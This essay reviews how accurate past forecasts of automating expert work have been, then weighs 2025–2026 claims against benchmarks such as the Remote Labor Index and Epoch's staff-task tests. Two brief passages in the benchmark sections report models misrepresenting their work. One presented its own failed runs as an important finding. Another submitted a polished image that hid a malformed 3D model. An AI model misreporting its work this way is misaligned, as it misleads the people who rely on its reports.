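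| 2023 | Build a payment website from scratch | By 2028 | About 2025 |
| 2023 | Wire a new house | 2040 | Not yet |
| 2023 | Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 | Partly: a conference workshop accepted an AI-written paper in 2025 |
| 2023 | Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | 2026 |
| 2023 | Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | 2026 |

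The Putnam entry is based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The outcome years are those of public demonstrations. A laboratory could often have done the task somewhat earlier, so the forecasts may have been later relative to actual progress than the table shows.

The researchers were least accurate about mathematics. They expected a famous open problem to take 27 years to solve, but it took three. They also expected machines to be able to wire houses five years before machines could prove publishable theorems. Their predictions about physical tasks were either too optimistic, as with laundry, or are for dates that are still far off.

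A table based on the 2022 survey would be similar. Predicted dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved by only one year on average. The broader forecast changed much more. In 2016, respondents estimated that machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Respondents estimated 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, so the large revision came after the progress.

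Walsh had found similar expectations in early 2017. He asked when a computer would be able to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. The AI researchers he surveyed gave a 50% chance by 2061, and the readers of the news website gave the same chance by 2039. Walsh suggested at the time that the public's hopes needed dampening. AI researchers' estimates have since moved more than halfway to the public's date, if the two slightly different questions are comparable.

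### Why all occupations came 69 years after all tasks

The 2023 survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They forecast a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years after the date forecast for every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. All three surveys had a gap of more than 60 years.

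Grace and colleagues do not know why people answered the questions about tasks and occupations differently, but they suggest several possibilities. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Some may also have thought only of physical work when they pictured whole jobs, or estimated when employers would use the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

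In the last case, respondents forecast adoption when the question was about capability. Asking whether a machine can do a job, rather than a task, brings to mind clients, licences and colleagues as well as the machine. Starting with the hardest occupation probably pushed the date back further, since the answer depends entirely on the last occupation to be automated. These explanations do not make the two dates compatible, so at least one date is a poor guide.

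Smaller changes of wording also affected the forecasts. People asked to name the year in which machines would have a given chance of doing every task put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability in set years put it 34 years away.

Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers), science (77) and health care (56) as likely to be among the last occupations automated. They apparently expected the work they found hardest, which was often their own, to be hardest for machines.

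### The 2022 tournament

Surveys of this kind give people little reason to think hard about their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix that with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded accuracy and good arguments. The 169 participants included specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, as well as superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

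By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both did badly on AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI had achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
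| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. Faster progress in language models raised all four results together, so it is fairer to count them as one large misjudgment about the pace of AI than as four separate errors. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the specialists'.

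Specialists were less surprised, perhaps because they had followed the technology more closely. Superforecasters often start from how quickly things have changed in the past, which works well for most political and economic questions but badly when the rate of change is rising.

### How mathematics overtook the forecasts

The olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students, with six problems over two days. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five, enough for a gold medal. A year later the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

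Machines went from solving Olympiad problems to doing research in little more than a year. Many people had expected a long wait, because Olympiad problems have known solutions. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

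On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until, by Alpöge's account, Claude got far ahead near the end. Someone who requires a machine to work entirely alone could refuse to count this proof, but excluding it would change the survey's error very little.

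The progress extended well beyond a single famous proof. In October OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and published solutions or progress on 372 of them. The next day it withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top hundred had been solved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

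AI probably improved so quickly at mathematics because a computer can check the work, as it can in chip design and programming. A model can therefore attempt millions of proofs in training and learn from the ones that work. Forecasters who judged the task by how hard people find it had no reason to expect such fast progress.

The effect on mathematicians' jobs is not yet known, since official counts for late 2026 do not exist. In a survey by three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about 70 per cent of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI published its results in October. Their answers are employment forecasts, whose accuracy depends on whether universities, which also pay mathematicians to teach, will keep hiring them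 when machines can prove theorems.

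## Which errors recur, and what causes them?

Several researchers have scored large, mixed sets of technology forecasts. Few of these forecasts concern expert work, but the results give a rough standard for judging the ones that do.

### Studies that scored many forecasts at once

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications came true, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright thought computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities were rising.

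*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright scored 100 of the book's forecasts. Eight experts rated each one from 1 (remarkable and true) to 5 (absurd), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 met that standard. Satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst. Many forecasts were ambiguous, the judges differed widely, and nobody had recorded which forecasts seemed obvious in 1967.

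Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser concludes that the pair were hugely overconfident. Their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, gave odds that imply a chance of up to 83 per cent, so they must have rated the main list higher.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter test, under which the event had to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the due date. A five-year forecast therefore had a margin of a year and a half each way. Coons's five-year forecast of drawing consoles for one-person offices would fail, because the consoles took about eighteen years to arrive. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did.

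Fye and colleagues found that numerical methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. Predicted dates were too late as often as they were too early.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much more favourable results. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020, some of them from a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists score them from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if anyone in the world had a working system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

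Kott and Perconti made this test easier by giving partial credit and by accepting systems that had arrived long before 2020, but harder by treating hedged forecasts as definite and by having the scientists score them two years before they were due. Nobody counted the technologies the forecasters had failed to predict, which Kott and Perconti consider a serious limitation. Their hit rate is not comparable with that of Fye and colleagues, because they tested whether a machine existed by a distant date, while Fye and colleagues tested whether it arrived near the forecast date.

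In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It separated claims about what technology would be able to do from claims about how it would affect the economy or culture. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. The table below leaves out ambiguous predictions, and its last column is calculated from Karnofsky's figures.

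| Writer | All predictions correct | About what technology could do | About its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 |
| All three | 44% of 389 | 51% of 216 | 35% of 173 |

All three writers did worse at predicting effects than at predicting technology. The scoring was quick, and Arb had to fill in dates for most predictions because the writers gave none. But Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found the same difference in an older set of American forecasts. Fewer than half of those forecasts had come true or were coming true, and experts did hardly better than anyone else.

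Karnofsky considers these records respectable for casual guesses. He has a stake in the question because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics of that claim often cite futurists' poor record.

Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score because most of the predicted dates have not yet passed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of 95 forecasts to a single year. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did a similar share of the non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than lay people.

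Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that that conclusion came from a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had thought a spreadsheet column marked who was an expert, but it recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. When the predictions are sorted by occupation, 27 per cent of those from AI researchers put the date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 54 per cent of those from the smaller community working specifically on general intelligence. The data are sparse, and they show that the groups disagree but not which one is right.

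### Macro-myopia

Tom Maver, who founded a research group on computers in architecture at the University of Strathclyde in 1969, accused his own field of seven "deadly sins" in 1995. Reffat (2006) summarises them in *Computing in Architectural Design*. The first is to be "macro-myopic", or to overestimate a technology's short-term impact and underestimate its long-term impact. Maver had in mind doctoral theses that promised a fully integrated system for every design decision. He also accused researchers of failing to test their programs or to ask whether architects found them useful.

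In a later talk, *Predicting the Past, Remembering the Future*, Maver blamed society as a whole for macro-myopia, but his examples show only underestimates. According to Maver, the British government declined to support a national telephone system in 1880 because the country had enough small boys to carry messages. He also quoted IBM's Thomas Watson as seeing a world market for about five computers, but historians have found no record of Watson saying so.

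Drafting fairly well fits Maver's idea of macro-myopia, the tendency to overestimate change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. The consoles that Coons expected by 1969 came late, but the number of drafting jobs fell 43 per cent in the thirty years after 1995, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth more than once in that period. Mathematics does not fit, because AI researchers in 2023 underestimated progress over the next three years. Macro-myopia also can't be tested without a date at which the short term ends, because any forecast that failed early and came true later seems to confirm it.

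Whether a forecast holds up can depend as much on its wording as on its date. Mitchell's 1977 textbook was nearly right that computers would become established in architects' offices in the 1980s. According to *Architectural Blatherations*, a scathing website by a former architecture student, his preface also said that computers would transform practice in that decade. That stronger claim failed, since only a quarter of British practices used two-dimensional CAD by 1989.

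### When cheaper work means more jobs, or fewer

Many forecasters expect a machine that does most of a job to replace most of the workers. Whether it does depends on the tasks left to people and on how customers respond to lower prices.

Suppose a machine makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster. The job then takes

*t* = (1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*

of its former time. If 60 per cent of the job becomes ten times faster, *t* is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, and each worker produces 1/0.46 = 2.17 times as much.

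If the price falls in proportion, it drops to 0.46 of its old level. With a constant price elasticity of demand *e*, customers buy 2.17^*e* times as much. Dividing by output per worker gives the new level of employment:

2.17^*e* / 2.17 = 2.17^(*e* − 1)

At *e* = 1.5 there are 47 per cent more jobs, at *e* = 0.5 there are 32 per cent fewer, and at *e* = 1 employment stays the same.

The calculation assumes that labour is the only cost, the software is free, competition passes the whole saving on to customers, and wages and quality don't change. It also assumes that customers can't do the work themselves and that no other occupation takes it over. If wages instead make up only half the price, the price falls to 0.73 of its old level rather than 0.46, and customers have less reason to buy more.

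| Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs if labour is the whole price | Change in jobs if labour is half the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −32% | −46% |
| 1 | 0% | −37% |
| 1.5 | +47% | −26% |
| 2 | +117% | −14% |

In the second case, the elasticity would have to be about 2.5 to keep employment steady. An architect's fee is a small part of a building's cost, so even a large cut in fees may bring in few extra clients.

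The part of the job that the machine doesn't do limits the gain. In this example, even an infinitely fast machine would raise output per worker to only 2.5 times its original level, because the remaining 40 per cent of the work would take as long as before. Raising the automated share from 60 to 90 per cent, at the same tenfold speed, would raise output to 5.3 times its original level. Misjudging how much of the job can be automated therefore usually matters more than misjudging how fast the machine will be.

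Coding tools show this effect. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, lines of code rose 17.3-fold but releases rose only 1.3-fold. If writing code had been the only step to speed up, and had sped up 17.3-fold, it would originally have made up about a quarter of the work behind a release.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bessen, the economist who compared typesetters with graphic designers, also wrote about bank tellers. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970 and had about 400,000 by 2010. Handing out cash had been a large part of a teller's work, but there were still more than half a million tellers in 2010.

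Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each branch. Bessen reported that the average urban branch had about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The new branches made up for most of the loss, leaving the total number of urban tellers at about 93 per cent of its earlier level (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). The remaining tellers spent more time selling loans, cards and other services.

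The extra branches were not all due to cash machines. During the same period, American states and then Congress relaxed limits on where banks could open branches, so banks might have expanded even without the machines.

The number of tellers then fell from about 600,000 in 2008 to about 350,000 in 2023. Cash machines had taken over only one task in the branch, but customers could now pay bills, move money and deposit cheques by phone, so they had little reason to visit, and banks were closing branches. In 2010, the previous forty years of teller employment did support the claim that automation creates jobs, but a forecast based on them would have been badly wrong about the next fifteen.

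Elasticity can also fall over time. Bessen found that the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth fell by 98 per cent during the nineteenth century, while the number of weavers grew, because people who had owned very few clothes bought more as prices dropped. Once most people had enough clothes, they bought little extra cloth when prices fell further, and weaving jobs declined. Assuming a constant *e* is therefore safest for small changes over a few years.

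### Why use lags behind ability

People don't always adopt a technology once it becomes feasible. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay notes that Kahn and Wiener expected automated shops in their 1967 forecasts. These were feasible by the end of the century, but customers did not want them. Kahn and Wiener also pictured people at terminals connected to a central computer and did not anticipate personal computers. In 1964, Coons had made the same mistake about how people would get access to computers.

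Institutions can reject a method that works. Maver's *How CAAD is changing society's role in architecture* describes a 1970s experiment in which more than twenty nursery-school teachers used simple programs to design a small school. Every teacher produced a workable plan, and teams then combined the best features. Architecture tutors could not tell the teachers' designs from professional ones in quality, and teachers in another city preferred the teachers' designs. The research council that had paid for the study objected that it was too interventionist, not that the method had failed, and refused to fund more. The experiment covered only one small building type, and the account comes from the researcher who ran the project.

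New tools also cost more than their purchase price. According to an article in the architecture magazine Common Edge, American architects in the late 1980s did not know how to include hardware, software and training in their fees. Medium-sized studios borrowed heavily to buy a few workstations, and drawings went out late and full of mistakes. Because these costs come before the savings, an office can be worse off in the year it adopts a tool that eventually saves money.

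Legal responsibility also slows adoption, but requiring a responsible person does not determine how many such people an employer needs. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, but radiologists did far fewer readings in total. Where no law requires a check, people may stop checking, as happened with many code changes at the software firm that doubled its output.

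### Forecasters who sell or build the thing

Many optimistic forecasts came from people with something to sell. In *At the Push of a Button*, Atkinson (2016) recounts that the electronics company RCA and the appliance maker Whirlpool showed a supposedly computer-controlled "Miracle Kitchen" in 1956 that was a mock-up worked by hand and by remote control. A ball-bearing manufacturer commissioned pictures of automated homes. In architecture, Martens, Koutamanis and Brown recall in *Predicting the Future from Past Experience* that software distributors' first argument was always higher productivity, but say that CAD at first mostly reproduced existing working habits on a screen.

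Sincere forecasters can also be a biased sample. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and that forecasts of early arrival are more likely to be published. AI Impacts guessed that choosing an optimistic group moves the median date about two decades earlier, and that using voluntary statements instead of surveys moves it by less than a decade.

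Financial or professional interest doesn't explain the opposite error, underestimating automation. The AI researchers who expected a famous open problem to remain unsolved until 2050 were building the technology, and would have gained more by predicting an earlier solution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had no financial stake when it forecast three times too many desktop publishers.

### The cases compared

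The table covers 41 forecasts and leaves out most that were too vague to score. "Too bold" means less happened than forecast, or it happened later. "Too cautious" means more happened, or it happened sooner. A dash means there was no clear error of that kind.

Twenty-one of the forecasts were too bold, six were too cautious, six, all about employment, had the direction wrong, and eight were right or nearly right. Four of the six that were too cautious date from 2002 or later and concern office or intellectual work. These counts are not a success rate, because the list is made up of remembered forecasts. Fye and colleagues found early and late errors about equally common.

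| Forecast | Timing | Scope | Mechanism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine intelligence** | | | | |
| Simon, 1957: chess champion by 1967 | 30 years late | – | Speed did more than he expected | Too bold |
| Simon, 1957: important theorem by 1967 | 9 to 59 years late | – | – | Too bold |
| Simon, 1957: most psychological theories are programs by 1967 | Late | – | Needed cheap computers | Too bold |
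| Minsky, 1964: a computer takes facts in English and decides by 1970 | 52 years late | – | – | Too bold |
| Minsky, 1964: computers may match people by 1994 | At least 30 years late | – | – | Too bold |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995: chess champion in 1997 | – | – | – | **Right** |
| **Architecture and drafting** | | | | |
| Coons, 1964: consoles for one-person offices by 1969 | 13 years late | – | Own computers, not shared ones | Too bold |
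| Minsky, 1964: a console for the price of a car by 1970 | 13 years late | – | – | Too bold |
| Mitchell, 1977: computers established in offices in the 1980s | – | Mainly word processing | – | **Nearly right** |
| Cross, 1977: CAD of very limited use to designers | – | Overlooked drawing | – | **Too cautious** |
| Braverman and Cooley, 1974–80: design work loses its skill | No date | – | Engineers took over drawing | Too bold |
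| Bureau, 1983: 318,000 drafters in 1995 | – | – | – | **Right** |
| Bureau, 1985: drafters grow by 1995 | – | – | Their industries grew too little | Wrong direction |
| **Other design and office work** | | | | |
| Bureau, 1985: designers grow by a quarter by 1995 | – | Grew twice as much | – | **Too cautious** |
| Bureau, 1985: typists grow slightly by 1995 | – | Software replaced more typing | – | Wrong direction |
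| Bureau, 2001: desktop publishers grow 67% by 2010 | – | – | Other workers learned the software | Wrong direction |
| The Grid, 2014: websites design themselves in 2015 | About 10 years late | – | Coding agents | Too bold |
| Girling, 2017: designers choose among software's variations by 2025 | – | – | Programs learned from pictures | **Right** |
| **Chips and programs** | | | | |
| Backus's team, 1954: FORTRAN ends coding and debugging | – | Debugging remained | – | Too bold |
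| COBOL's backers, 1959: business staff write programs | No date | Specialists wrote them | – | Too bold |
| Silicon-compiler promoters, 1980s: non-specialists design chips | No date | – | Configurable chips, then agents | Too bold |
| Martin, 1982: most computers work partly without programmers | No date | – | Spreadsheets | **Right** |
| Brooks, 1986: no tenfold gain from one technique by 1996 | – | – | – | **Right** |
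| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Months late | – | – | Too bold |
| **Medicine** | | | | |
| Zworykin, 1962: diagnostic computers and lifelong records by 2012 | – | Records spread, diagnosis didn't | – | Too bold |
| Schwartz, 1970: computers partly replace doctors' reasoning by 2000 | About 25 years late | – | – | Too bold |
| Maxmen, 1976: physicians obsolete by about 2025 | – | Number of doctors doubled | Nurses and assistants took on work without computers | Wrong direction |
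| Hinton, 2016: software reads scans better than radiologists by 2021 | At least 5 years late | Reading is part of the job | – | Too bold |
| **Management and law** | | | | |
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958: fewer middle managers in the 1980s | – | – | Managers often controlled the computers | Wrong direction |
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any job by 1985 | Over 40 years late | Physical work remains | – | Too bold |
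| Michael, 1962: machines think as well as middle-level staff by 1982 | 40 years late | – | – | Too bold |
| *Fortune*, 1984: expert systems succeed in very few uses | – | – | – | **Right** |
| Drucker, 1988: two-thirds fewer managers by 2008 | – | Managers' share of jobs grew | – | Wrong direction |
| Susskind, 1996: lawyers and clients use e-mail within 20 years | – | – | – | **Right** |
| Susskind, 1996: legal advice becomes shared information | – | Most advice still individual | – | Too bold |
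| Langlois, 2002: narrow machines stay the economic choice | – | Not in offices | One general model for many tasks | **Too cautious** |
| **Surveys and ratings** | | | | |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: creative work safe for decades | Early | – | Programs learned from examples | **Too cautious** |
| Popular reading of their 47%: half of jobs gone by 2033 | – | Took ability for job losses | – | Too bold |
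| AI researchers, 2016: robots fold laundry by 2022 | Late | – | – | Too bold |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of AI olympiad gold by mid-2025 | Early | – | – | **Too cautious** |
| AI researchers, 2023: famous mathematics problem solved by 2050 | 24 years early | – | – | **Too cautious** |

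## How should present claims about AI and expert work be judged?

Most forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 are not due yet, so nobody can score them. A reader can still estimate how likely each one is by identifying exactly what it claims and comparing that with current measurements of what AI can do, who uses it and what is happening to jobs.

### Claims made in 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. There is no agreed count of entry-level white-collar jobs, but the unemployment rate is easy to check. The American rate was 4.2 per cent when he made the claim, or about 7 million people, and 10 per cent would be about 17 million. Since 1948 the rate has reached 10 per cent only in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020, each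 time during or just after a severe recession.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence would exist. Under the demanding definition in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, one commercial system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of their labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

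The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80 per cent likely. For someone who gave the experts' median answers, the chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. The word "every" also pushes the date back, because a system that beat lawyers, architects and accountants at their desk work but failed in one other occupation would not count. These answers are therefore compatible with large changes in most expert work well before 2050.

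Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it surpasses every human expert, would happen before 2029. Erdil expects a longer wait than many people at AI companies, but 2040 is a decade earlier than the panel's date.

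Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects much faster change in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data. Todd projects that the company's model Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

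| Claim | Type | Due | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025: unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent, half of entry-level office jobs gone | Employment | May 2030 | The official unemployment rate; nothing agreed for the jobs |
| Tyler Cowen and Nate Silver, 2025: AI matches the best human forecasters | Capability | 2027 (Cowen); 2035–40 (Silver) | Scores on the same questions |
| Anson Ho, February 2026: AI stops failing every task in his job | Capability | End of the decade | Repeating his test |
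| Forecasting panel, 2026: one system beats top professionals in all desk occupations | Capability | 2050 (experts); 2047 (superforecasters) | A vote of the panel |
| Todd, November 2026: AI leads, then nearly runs, Anthropic's research | Capability and adoption | Mid-2027 and end of 2027 | Company data that outsiders can't see |
| Erdil, November 2026: full automation | Capability | 2040 | Depends on what counts as full |

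The economist Cowen and the election forecaster Silver disagreed about how soon AI would match expert human forecasters. Their claims are the easiest to score because forecasting is a narrow skill. The Forecasting Research Institute records that Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and Cowen one or two. A chart in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows that in May 2026 AI was approaching the combined forecast of the users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, but was still far behind the site's professional forecasters.

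### How good AI is at whole pieces of work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a person's without knowing which is which. At release, the best model equalled or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for its GPT-5.2. But GDPval gives the model a clear instruction and the files it needs, which somebody in an office would have to prepare.

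Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also object to choosing subjects by their share of the economy, as GDPval's designers did. They argue that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields, and their 206 tasks cover fields such as chip design, hardware design, law and finance. Neither benchmark's average is much help in judging a claim about architects, and a test built from architects' work is better.

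The Remote Labor Index comes closer to that. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including design and architecture. Scale AI, which built it with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. An AI agent attempts each whole project alone, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

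The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 38 of 240, or 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

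Better models produced only part of the rise. The testers also gave the agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, three times the usual limit. Spending all of that on a $200 project would save the client little.

One architecture project required a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements. Newer models drew the plan more accurately, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept even Fable 5's version as finished. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

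An automated judge tended to miss such faults. The researchers adjusted an AI judge until it matched human decisions on older models, then tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.25 per cent. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI-graded score is therefore reliable evidence of improvement, but not of how much of the work is good enough. Anthropic's 76 per cent for open-ended coding tasks is an AI-graded score.

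The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on the common practice of measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. In coding, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but across these freelance projects, AI's success did not fall as human working time rose. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't do some short jobs, such as transcribing music.

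Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks to AI, which failed them all. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to his colleagues' work. The two best models met 65 per cent of the standards for an employee's work. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece.

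Both leading models made mistakes. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included too much information, whereas a staff designer drew a clean, simple chart. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Newer models did better in November, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of other tests. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

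A simple model shows why average scores can rise for a long time before anyone hands the work over to an AI. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an AI meets each one independently with probability *p*. It then meets all ten with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Share of requirements met | Chance that the whole task is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but other results show the same pattern. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, the leading model scores 77.4 per cent on average but passes only 45.9 per cent of the tasks. The last few percentage points matter most, so employers may see little use in a system for years and then hand over a task within months. Epoch, for example, dropped basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one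 at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### How fast AI is improving

The best evidence on pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

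METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

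Forecasters have again underestimated the pace of AI progress on one measure that could be checked quickly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The best figure was then 1.5 hours. Experts' median answer was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The test is also nearing the limit of what it can measure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

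### Use at work and entry-level jobs

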